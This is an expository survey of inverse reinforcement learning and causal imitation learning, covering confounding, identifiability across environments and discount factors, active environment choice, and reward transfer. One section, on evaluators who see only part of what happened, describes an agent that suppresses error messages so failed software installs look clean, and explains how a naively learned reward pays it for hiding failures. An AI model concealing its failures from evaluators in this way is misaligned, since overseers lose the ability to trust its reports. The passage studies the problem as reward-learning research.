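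Adding variables can make imitation worse. In one simulation, the footage also shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car responds to the tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. If the car brakes when there is no tail light, bad weather is the more likely reason. So among the moments when it brakes, the driver's actions are correlated with the weather, even though the driver ignores the weather. An imitator that used only the front car's speed matched the demonstrator's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002, while one that also used the left-hand car's braking was off by 0.29. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar danger when a policy moves to a hospital whose devices are calibrated differently, where a copied correlation may not hold.

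If no set passes, the imitator may still be able to match an intermediate result. Suppose the reward depends on acceleration only through the gap between the cars, and the drone records the gap. If the imitator can learn from the data how acceleration affects the gap, it can look for an acceleration policy that produces the demonstrator's distribution of gaps, and the rewards will then match too. Whether such a policy exists depends on the probabilities as well as the diagram.

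Inferring a reward before learning a policy does not avoid confounding. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a driver reacts to a car horn that the observing drone cannot hear, and always earns a reward of 1. Every recorded combination of action and traffic therefore has the same reward, so standard IRL infers a constant reward, and its policy earns 0.5.

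They show that IRL works again if the diagram makes it possible to calculate each candidate policy's expected reward from the data, had the data included rewards. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that solves

min over π, max over r: Σ r(x,z) (ρ(x,z) − ρ_π(x,z))

where ρ and ρ_π are the frequencies of actions x and relevant variables z under the demonstrator and under π. If the result is zero or less, π does at least as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward. It can even do better. In an unconfounded example, the driver acted at random and earned 0.5, but knowing the rough form of the reward was enough to find a policy that earned 1. Simulations in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a similar result, with causal IRL outperforming the expert and causal cloning only matching it.

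The reward r in this calculation is a worst case, and nothing shows that it is the true one. Removing the confounding still leaves the ambiguities described in the earlier sections. The observer also has to know the diagram, which demonstrations alone generally do not determine.

### Bounds when it does not

Even with confounding, the data put limits on the reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let m(s,a) be the demonstrator's average reward when it takes action a in state s. The average reward r(s,a) for taking a regardless of the hidden information must then satisfy

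m(s,a) π(a|s) ≤ r(s,a) ≤ m(s,a) π(a|s) + 1 − π(a|s)

On the occasions when the demonstrator chose a, the average was m(s,a). On the others, a might have given anything from 0 to 1. In the coin game, m is 1 and each call has probability 0.5, so the reward for always calling "heads" is between 0.5 and 1. The true value is 0.5. (An observer who does not see payments has to consider a range of values for m as well.)

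The same reasoning applies to the dynamics. Suppose an agent moves from home on two visits out of three and always arrives at work. It may move only when it can see that the road is clear, so the chance that a move at an arbitrary moment would succeed could be anything from 67 to 100 percent.

Ruan and colleagues proved in 2024 that if hidden information can affect both the reward and the next state, no policy based on the visible state is guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator. If every combination of states, actions and rewards has positive probability, some world consistent with the data makes all such policies worse than the demonstrator. If only the reward or only the next state is confounded, their algorithms search for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator in the worst case within the bounds. In a driving simulation with hidden road conditions, the version for confounded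 rewards earned more reward than ordinary cloning or standard adversarial imitation.

A search of this kind can still fail. In the coin game, which has a confounded reward and no next state, no imitator can match the demonstrator without seeing the coin. When the reward is confounded, an imitator can pass the worst-case test only by spending more time in rewarding states than the demonstrator did, to make up for choosing actions there without seeing what the demonstrator saw. The observer must also know something about the form of the reward. If any nonnegative reward is possible and the demonstrator takes each action at least some of the time, no policy passes the test.

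### Learning the hidden context from history

Hidden information is less of an obstacle if it stays the same for a while. Suppose the coin is flipped once at the start of each episode and the result holds for many rounds. The demonstrator then calls "heads" throughout some episodes and "tails" throughout others, which someone choosing at random would almost never do. The observer can tell from the calls how the coin landed in each episode.

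An imitator playing a new episode has no such calls to rely on, but it may get other clues. Suppose a signal after each call shows whether it was right, with 80 percent accuracy. If the imitator guesses "heads" and the signal shows "wrong", the probability that the coin shows heads is 20 percent. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why an imitator trained by cloning can get this wrong. It has learned from histories in which the demonstrator made the calls, so it treats its own guess as if the demonstrator had made it. If the demonstrator is right 95 percent of the time, the imitator takes its own call of "heads" as 19 to 1 evidence for heads, which outweighs the signal's 4 to 1 evidence against. It puts the probability of heads at 83 percent, calls "heads" again, and becomes still more confident.

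Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In their version, with five options, a latched imitator was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 rounds. Latching was less common with less reliable demonstrators, because their choices were weaker evidence. The remedy is to treat the imitator's own past actions as interventions, which carry no information about the context. Methods that let the imitator practice in the environment or consult the demonstrator during training do this, and they matched the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information. These methods also require that the imitator can recover from early mistakes. History would not help if the coin were flipped again every round.

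Some influences may be hidden from the demonstrator too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline tickets. Pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which the records omit. Recorded prices also reflect fluctuations in operating costs that the experts did not know about when they set their margins. An imitator should try to infer the season but filter out the cost fluctuations. Shao and colleagues assume that this noise simply adds to the action and that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to today's. The older history hₜ₋ₖ can then serve as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. The imitator looks for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history:

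E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

This identifies the best policy based on history, but not the experts' hidden information. The larger k is, the less older history predicts the present, and the harder the policy is to estimate.

### People of different types

Economists face the same problem when people differ in lasting ways that the data do not record. Suppose that in the two-state world, half the people move from home on 90 percent of their visits there, and the other half on 10 percent. In the pooled data, people move half the time, so the two actions look equally good. Two answers can look equally good for the same reason when annotators disagree.

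Panel data, which follow the same people over time, can separate the types, but two visits per person are not quite enough. With these types, people would move on both visits 41 percent of the time and stay on both 41 percent of the time, but the same would be true if 39 percent of people always moved and the rest moved on 18 percent of visits. A third visit distinguishes the two explanations, because people would move on all three visits 36.5 percent of the time with the original types and 39.4 percent with the alternative. In general, separating k types this way takes 2k − 1 visits per person. The observer can then infer a reward for each type, with the usual ambiguity.

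The calculation assumes that a person's type never changes and that, given the type, one choice does not influence the next. The observer must also allow for where people are when the records begin, because people who like being at home are more likely to be there already. The study of fiction readers that Rawat and Rust describe also allowed for unobserved differences between readers.

### Mistaken beliefs

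A demonstrator and an observer who see the same state may still disagree about what will happen next. Econometricians usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. Suppose instead that the MCE agent in the two-state world, with λ = 1, wrongly believes that moving from home succeeds only half the time. It then moves from home with probability 0.63 and stays at work with probability 0.89. What the observer infers from these two numbers depends on what the observer takes as given:

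| Assumption | Inference |
|---|---|
| Beliefs are correct, and moving has a reward of 0 | Staying at home has a reward of 0.28 and staying at work 1.26 |
| The true rewards are known, and the agent knows that staying always works | The agent believes that moving succeeds 50 percent of the time from home and always from work |

Both explanations fit the behavior perfectly, because the formula that turns an MCE policy into a reward works with any transition probabilities. Choices alone therefore can never distinguish a pessimist from someone who likes being at home.

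Professional tennis is a case where the reward is easier to guess than the beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), the action is whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Rawat and Rust explain that it is reasonable to assume the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption, together with restrictions on the form of the beliefs, makes it possible to infer how servers think each direction affects their chances of winning.

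If servers were playing a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy, all their possible serve strategies would give the same probability of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They also used dynamic programming to calculate the best serve strategies and found that these would significantly raise most elite servers' probability of winning. According to GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), a summary from Georgetown University, Roger Federer could have improved his chances just by changing where he served at different stages of a game.

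Whether this shows mistaken beliefs depends on the assumed reward. A server who also enjoys winning points outright, or wants to save energy, might choose the same serves with accurate beliefs. Professionals with a lot of money at stake plausibly want only to win, but few other settings have such an obvious reward.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's behavior may have less information than the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models an evaluator who sees an observation o and assigns a probability B(τ|o) to each trajectory τ that could have produced it. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so the log may contain no errors even after a failure.

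Suppose a successful installation has a return of 1, a visible failure 0 and a hidden failure −1. A clean log means either a success or a hidden failure, and the evaluator thinks 10 percent of clean logs are hidden failures. If the evaluator judges logs by expected return, a clean log is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. Noisy comparisons with a known β would reveal that figure. A reward learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything would assign 0.8 to every trajectory with a clean log, and an agent trained on this reward would gain 0.8 by hiding a failure.

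Modeling the evaluator's beliefs corrects the interpretation but does not settle the returns. If a and b are the returns of a success and a hidden failure, the comparisons show only that

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.8

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = b = 0.8, which would make hiding a failure as good as succeeding. Suppose a second evaluator has the same preferences but thinks half of all clean logs conceal failures. This evaluator considers a clean log and a visible failure equally good, so 0.5a + 0.5b = 0. Only a = 1 and b = −1 satisfy both equations.

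More generally, knowing the evaluators' beliefs is enough to identify the returns up to a constant, as long as any two candidate rewards whose returns differ by more than a constant also imply different expected returns for at least some pair of observations. Assumptions about the reward can help, because the same few step rewards may contribute to the returns behind many different logs. But we have to be right about what the evaluators believe. If the first evaluator actually trusted every clean log completely, 0.8 would be the return of a success, and that evaluator's comparisons would contain no information about hidden failures.

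## Combining several environments, discount factors and experts

When the reward has the form r(s,a), a noisy agent's behavior in one environment determines the reward up to one free number per state, the potential Φ(s). The shaping term γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behavior in one environment usually affects it in another. If the agent has the same reward in both environments, the only changes that can't be detected from its behavior are those that are shaping terms in both.

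Suppose an observer watches MCE agents in the original two-state world and in the swapped variant, where the two actions trade effects at home. Write h and k for the potentials of home and work. Behavior in each world hides changes of these forms:

| State | Action | Hidden in the original world | Hidden in the swapped world |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | −0.1h | 0.9k − h |
| home | move | 0.9k − h | −0.1h |
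| work | stay | −0.1k | −0.1k |
| work | move | 0.9h − k | 0.9h − k |

A change can stay hidden in both worlds even if it comes from a different potential in each. Here, the rows for work imply that the two potentials are equal. The rows for home then give −0.1h = 0.9k − h, so h = k, and the change adds the same constant to all four rewards. Adding the second world therefore leaves one free number instead of two.

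### The equations for two agents

The observer can also calculate the reward directly. The earlier formula expresses an MCE agent's reward through its policy and its soft values. If two agents share a reward, the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The observer knows everything except the values V₁ and V₂. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant c to every reward raises V₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either policy.

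Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if this is the only freedom left, and called such pairs of environments value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. Let P₁ᵃ and P₂ᵃ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a, and I the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

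[ I − γ₁P₁ᵃ , I − γ₂P₂ᵃ ]

for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations.

In the two-state example, the required rank is 3. With λ = 1, the agent in the original world moves from home with probability 0.665, while the agent in the swapped world stays with that probability. They behave identically at work. The equations for work give V₁ = V₂ in both states. The equation for staying at home becomes

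−1.094 + 0.1 V(home) = −0.408 + V(home) − 0.9 V(work)

so V(work) − V(home) = 0.686/0.9 = 0.762. The equation for moving from home gives the same result and adds nothing, which is why the rank is 3 and not 4. Putting the difference back into the reward formula shows that staying at work gives 1 more than any other action, and that the other three rewards are equal.

Two environments can also test the assumption that the agents share a reward. In a single environment, any noisy policy can be explained by some reward, but the equations for two environments can contradict each other, in which case no shared reward explains both agents. If the agents share an unknown λ, the scale of the reward cannot be determined, as in a single environment.

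### Two discount factors in one environment

The agents can also face the same dynamics but discount the future differently. Suppose that in the original world one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If a change in the rewards leaves both agents' behavior the same, the rewards for staying give 0.1h₁ = 0.5h₂ and 0.1k₁ = 0.5k₂, where the subscripts refer to the agents. The reward for moving from home gives 0.9k₁ − h₁ = 0.5k₂ − h₂. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives 0.8k₁ = 0.8h₁, so again the change can only add the same constant to every reward.

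According to Rolland and colleagues, two different discount factors are enough to identify the reward exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. This condition fails if the actions do not affect where the agent goes. For example, if there were two states and both actions always took the agent to the other state, no pair of discount factors would identify the reward.

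Cao and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. From a policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behavior almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error, from all six random starting points. They also proved that two discount factors are enough for a noisy linear controller with a quadratic reward and one state variable. (The control must be able to shift the average next state, a condition they leave out.)

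Some pairs satisfy the rank condition but are of little practical use. In the two-state world, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would identify the reward in theory. But the second agent would move from home with probability 0.663 instead of 0.665, and an observer would need hundreds of thousands of visits by each agent to measure the difference reliably. A tiny error in the estimated dynamics can also raise the rank of the matrix, so that a pair appears to satisfy the condition when it does not. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated dynamics, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to be large enough compared with the estimation error. This value measures how far the matrix is from having a lower rank.

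### Unknown planning horizons

People rarely state their discount factors, which can differ even when their goals are the same. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may all want to get patients off ventilators but give different weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors for noisy experts, either no reward fits their behavior, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may not be the true one.

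The two-state world shows how misleading a perfect fit can be. Suppose the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9 and 0.7. One reward, up to a constant, reproduces both policies:

| State | Action | True reward | Reward inferred with the wrong discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 0 | 0 |
| home | move | 0 | −0.63 |
| work | stay | 1 | 1.07 |
| work | move | 0 | 0.70 |

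In this small world, any two unequal discount factors would fit perfectly, each pair with its own reward. Larger problems can have many more equations than unknowns, so a wrong guess about the discount factors is more likely to produce a contradiction. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, only a small set of discount factors fitted once there were more than two experts, but they do not prove that this holds in general.

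Their algorithms search over discount factors and, for each candidate set, look for a reward that fits. For optimal experts, they had to change Ng and Russell's heuristic, which separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. A direct extension to several experts sometimes assigned the same discount factor to experts who behaved differently, by choosing a reward under which their policies were equally good. The new version requires each expert's policy to be strictly better than the others' in at least one state.

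### Environments that add nothing

Two different environments can leave the same changes to the reward undetectable. Suppose a second agent in the two-state world succeeds in moving only half the time, but has a discount factor of 0.947 instead of 0.9. These two differences cancel exactly. For any reward, the second agent chooses each action with the same probability as the first, so observing it adds no information about the reward.

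Some parts of a reward cannot be identified from behavior in any environment. If the two-state world also had weather that the agent could not influence, a bonus of 5 for every rainy step would raise the expected returns of all policies equally, so the agent's choices could not reveal whether it likes rain. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its current one. They proved that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward cannot be identified up to a constant from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

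This matters in economics, where people often respond to conditions they do not control. One of their experiments used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which the firm's decisions do not affect. Observing two firms whose productivity fluctuated by different amounts gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward would have required a rank of 799.

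The unidentified part of the reward did not matter for predicting the behavior of a third firm with much larger fluctuations. Rolland and colleagues proved that all rewards consistent with the first two experts give the right policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. In a grid world with exogenous wind, they reached this point after observing four experts. The reward was still not fully identified, but the one they recovered led to optimal behavior under any other distribution of wind directions.

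They also identified the investment model's reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. This assumption determined even the additive constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities equals a nonzero constant. The result depends on choosing the right quantities.

### Choosing tasks for an optimal agent

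Two environments are often enough to identify a noisy agent's reward. But an optimal agent's behavior gives only inequalities, so an observer needs more environments and has to choose them well. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can set the transition probabilities at will. They assume that rewards depend only on the state.

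Suppose the two-state world also has a café with a reward of 0.3, while home gives 0 and work gives 1. The observer first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. The observer then builds a world in which the agent can either stay at the café forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to work with probability p and otherwise permanently to home. An optimal agent gambles when p is above 0.3 and stays when p is below it. Each new world with a different p can halve the range of possible rewards for the café, so ten worlds narrow it to about 0.001.

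The gamble resembles the lotteries that economists use to measure utility, but here the observer only watches what the agent does. The observer can test every other state in the same environment by giving each its own gamble, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The reward's scale and an additive constant remain unknown. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability because neither affects optimal behavior in any environment. They also have to rule out a constant reward, which would fit any behavior.

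Real experimenters have less freedom to choose environments. For a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule in which the experimenter always picks the one whose least informative possible result would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They proved that this rule nearly matches the best possible strategy if it gets a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tested it on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result they got from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

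In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known task reward to the person's unknown one. For example, a car might get points for parking, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbors. If the observer can choose the task reward, it can measure the unknown reward in the same units, so even the scale is identifiable. In the two-state world, the observer could give the agent a bonus for each step at home. An optimal agent would leave work if the bonus was above 1 and stay if it was below, so a binary search over bonuses would find the value of being at work.

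If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never identify the reward, because the same task could come up every day. But the observer could then copy the first demonstration, so Amin and colleagues instead count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the observer's policy is worse than the person's by more than ε. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behavior. Their algorithm surrounds the rewards that are still possible with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and uses the best policy for the reward at its center. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the center, so the algorithm can discard the other half and fit a smaller ellipsoid. It makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them.

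### Choosing the most informative dynamics

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose environments for an MCE agent. In each round, the observer picks one of a fixed list of possible dynamics and sees one or more expert trajectories. The aim is to learn a reward that works under all the listed dynamics, so they measure the largest loss of return, including the bonus for randomness, from following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the observer must know λ.

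For each set of dynamics, some changes to the weights alter the expert's policy and others do not. The directions that do make up the identifiable subspace. In the endless two-state world, with one weight for each of the four rewards, this subspace has two dimensions in either the original or the swapped world. Together the two worlds cover three dimensions, and the missing one is the constant. (The tasks that Villin and colleagues study have a deadline and a reward that does not change over time, so a single environment can reveal more.)

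The method has two phases:

- During a warm-up, the observer cycles through all the dynamics until its estimate of the reward is fairly reliable.
- From then on, it picks the dynamics with the largest information gain. This is the largest value, over all directions in the identifiable subspace, of the information that these dynamics would add divided by the information already collected.

Information here means how strongly the expert's policy responds to a change of the weights in a given direction. Suppose the observer has seen 45 demonstrations in the original two-state world and five in the swapped one. Another demonstration in the swapped world would increase the observer's information by 1/5 in a direction that only that world reveals. Another demonstration in the original world would increase it by at most 1/45 in any direction, so the observer should choose the swapped world.

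Villin and colleagues proved that after the warm-up, the largest loss under the listed dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The number of listed dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. Under unlisted dynamics, there may be an additional loss from directions that none of the listed dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot remove it.

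They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using lists of ten dynamics and one trajectory per round. When all ten dynamics revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. The advantage was greatest on lists where some dynamics were similar and others unusual. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 trajectories, multiplied by 100:

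| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the behavior from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When both used only one environment, IRL did worse than copying the behavior, so inferring a reward is not always an advantage when conditions change.

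A second test used lists of 100 mazes with three goals. Active choice reached the same loss with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The paper bases its claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations on this result. But the result comes from the version without a warm-up, which the theorem does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. The theorem's warm-up length depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers used a third of the trajectories for it.

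The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An MCE expert in an open maze of this kind wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. An optimal expert's behavior would reveal less there, because it could break ties in any way.

All these environments were small enough to solve exactly. The method also needs a new policy for each set of dynamics it uses, which would take a lot of resources for many complex environments.

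### Opponents who respond to the observer

In a game, an agent's environment includes the other players, so an observer who is also a player can change that environment by changing its own strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. The follower's choices are noisy in the same way as an MCE agent's, and depend on its average reward against the leader's strategy.

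Suppose a ranger patrols a forest on half of all days, chosen at random, and two poachers decide each day whether to go there. Staying away is worth 0 to both. The first poacher gets 2 on a day without a patrol and 0 on a day with one. The second has bribed the patrol and gets 1 either way. Going is worth 1 on average to both, so with λ = 1 each goes with probability 0.73. If the ranger began patrolling every day, the first poacher's probability would fall to 0.5 and the second's would stay at 0.73. The ranger could not determine whether more patrols would help using only data from the old schedule, however much there was.

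Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games this ambiguity prevents the leader from finding a nearly optimal strategy if it observes the follower's responses to only one fixed strategy. Whichever strategy it fixes and however long it observes, it cannot guarantee with a probability above one half that its loss will fall below a certain positive amount. Their algorithm instead varies the leader's strategy, using the follower's past choices to select the strategies that would be most informative about how the follower responds.

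With K interactions and d reward features, the leader's loss shrinks roughly as d/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. In the hardest games, provably no algorithm can improve on this dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors. In simulations of anti-poaching patrols, actively varying the strategy improved both the estimate of the poacher's reward and the patrols based on it.

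## Using a learned reward under new dynamics

An observer often wants to use a reward learned in one environment in another. A robot, for instance, may learn in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's. The unidentified part of the reward, which was harmless in the original environment, can then determine what the agent does.

### The shaped reward in the swapped variant

Suppose an observer of the original two-state world settles on the shaped reward from earlier, with a potential of 10 at work and 0 at home. The observer writes it as r(s,a) and uses it in the swapped variant, where the two actions swap effects at home. The table compares this reward with the same shaping written as R(s,a,s′).

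| State | Action | Next state, swapped | Learned r(s,a) | Q⋆ | Learned R(s,a,s′) | Q⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | work | 0 | 63.9 | 9 | 9 |
| home | move | home | 9 | 90 | 0 | 8.1 |
| work | stay | work | 0 | 63.9 | 0 | 0 |
| work | move | home | −10 | 71 | −10 | −1.9 |

Under r(s,a), the agent gets 9 each time it presses "move" at home, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. It therefore stays at home forever and earns a true return of 0, when going to work would have earned 9. An agent that starts at work accepts the penalty of 10 for leaving, because the 90 it expects at home is still worth 81 after one step of discounting, and so it gives up a true return of 10.

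With R(s,a,s′), the 9 goes to whichever action leads to work, so the agent presses "stay" at home and the reward transfers.

Some shaped versions of r(s,a) do transfer. Let d be the potential of work minus the potential of home. In the swapped variant, the learned reward has the right optimal policy only if d is between about −2.35 and 0.91. Above this range the agent stays at home, and below it the agent shuttles, because leaving work yields more reward than staying there.

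The data do not restrict d to the range. If an observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent sets all the unknown values to zero, the inferred reward equals the advantages, which corresponds to d = 1 and fails. For the MCE agent, the same choice gives log π, with d = 0.76. As shown earlier, that reward fails for an MCE agent, but an optimal agent with it would go to work.

### Rewards for transitions that never happened

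Using R(s,a,s′) solves the problem with shaping but introduces another, because S′-redistribution can give any reward to transitions that never happen. In the original world, these include (home, stay, work) and (home, move, home), the transitions whose rewards matter at home in the swapped variant. If the learned reward for (home, stay, work) happened to be −1,000, the agent would never go to work.

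Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the dynamics change, a reward that differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution under the old dynamics can have very different averages under the new ones. For any choice of target numbers L(s,a), some such reward has an average of exactly L(s,a) under the new dynamics at every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For each of these states and actions, the rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

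For example, suppose moving from home succeeds 80 percent of the time in training and 81 percent afterwards, and the true reward is 0 whether the move succeeds or fails. If the learned reward is 20 for arriving and −80 for failing, its average is 0 in training but 1 afterwards. With rewards of 2,000 and −8,000, the average is still 0 in training but 100 afterwards.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate extended the result to every data source that is unaffected by S′-redistribution, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrations. A reward learned from any of these sources is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policy after the dynamics change, even if they change for only one state and action.

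Their example is a grid with slippery floors, where an agent that tries to go right lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally adjacent to that side, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these landings, and another −1 for the direct one and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for going left. Both rewards average 1 for going right and −1 for going left, so they explain the same behavior. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

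The theorem doesn't settle how well learned rewards transfer in practice, partly because it allows rewards of any size. If rewards in the 80 percent example had to lie between -1 and 1, raising the success rate to 81 percent could shift the average by at most 0.0125. A small change in the dynamics does serious damage only if the learned reward contains large positive and negative amounts that cancel in training.

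The second objection is that the theorem depends on the form of the reward, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If rewards have the form r(s,a), S′-redistribution is impossible, and noisy demonstrations leave only one number per state undetermined. That freedom is still enough to cause the failure in the swapped variant, but the learned reward is no longer arbitrary. Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on the task. If the reward is for arriving at work, the average reward for pressing a button changes with the dynamics, so no fixed r(s,a) is correct in both worlds. One can always add states that record the last transition, but the observer may have no data on them.

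### A new discount factor

Writing the shaping on the next state does not help if the discount factor changes, because γ is part of the formula. Suppose the observer learned a reward shaped with γ₁ and an agent uses it with γ₂. Then

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is shaping for the new discount factor, so it does not change which policies are optimal. The last term is a bonus or penalty that the agent receives every time it arrives in s′.

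In the original two-state world, let the potential of work be −10. With γ = 0.9, the resulting reward has the right optimal policy and gives −9 for moving from home to work, 2 for staying at work, 10 for leaving work and 0 for staying at home. If γ then drops to 0.5, going to work is still the best plan from home under the true reward, with a return of 1. But the learned reward now adds a penalty of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 to each step that ends at work, so the agent stays at home and earns 0.

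Skalse and Abate proved that a data source that leaves potential shaping undetermined can't guarantee the right optimal policy for a different discount factor. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, because the discount factor then doesn't affect the optimal policy. As with changes in the dynamics, the smaller the change in the discount factor, the more the learned reward must be distorted to produce a wrong choice. If the discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.91, an agent at home would choose wrongly only if the potential of work were above 91.

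An observer can run into both problems even in the original environment. Skalse and Abate showed that if the observer assumes slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor while learning, the reward learned under the standard behavioral models may not have the right optimal policy.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to prevent these failures is to rule out most of the shaping in advance. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) defines a learned reward as "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. The paper's method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), aims to learn such a reward by making it depend only on the state.

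AIRL trains a policy and a classifier in alternation. The classifier sees single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the expert instead of the learner:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, and f has two parts, each of which is a neural network in large problems:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The learner then improves its policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. If training succeeds, the learner matches the expert and f equals log π for the expert's policy. The term h is meant to absorb the shaping, so that g is the true reward up to a constant.

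Suppose that being at work gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does there, and being at home gives 0. With λ = 1, an MCE agent moves from home with probability 0.71 and stays at work with the same probability, so log π is −0.34 for these actions and −1.24 for the other two. At home, the two actions have the same g and differ only in where they lead. The gap of 0.9 between their log probabilities must therefore equal 0.9 × (h(work) − h(home)), so h is 1 higher at work. Setting h(home) to 0 gives g(home) = −1.24 and g(work) = −0.24. These values differ by 1, as the true rewards do, and an agent that used g in the swapped variant would go to work. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal log π, with h at zero.

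Fu and colleagues' theorem requires the true reward to depend only on the state, and the dynamics to be "decomposable", meaning roughly that chains of shared predecessors link all the states. If two state-only rewards explain the same noisy behavior, they differ by γ Σ p(s′|s,a) f(s′) − f(s) for some function f of the state. This difference cannot depend on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for every action. In a deterministic world, f must be equal in any two states that different actions can reach from the same state. If such links connect all the states, f is constant, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

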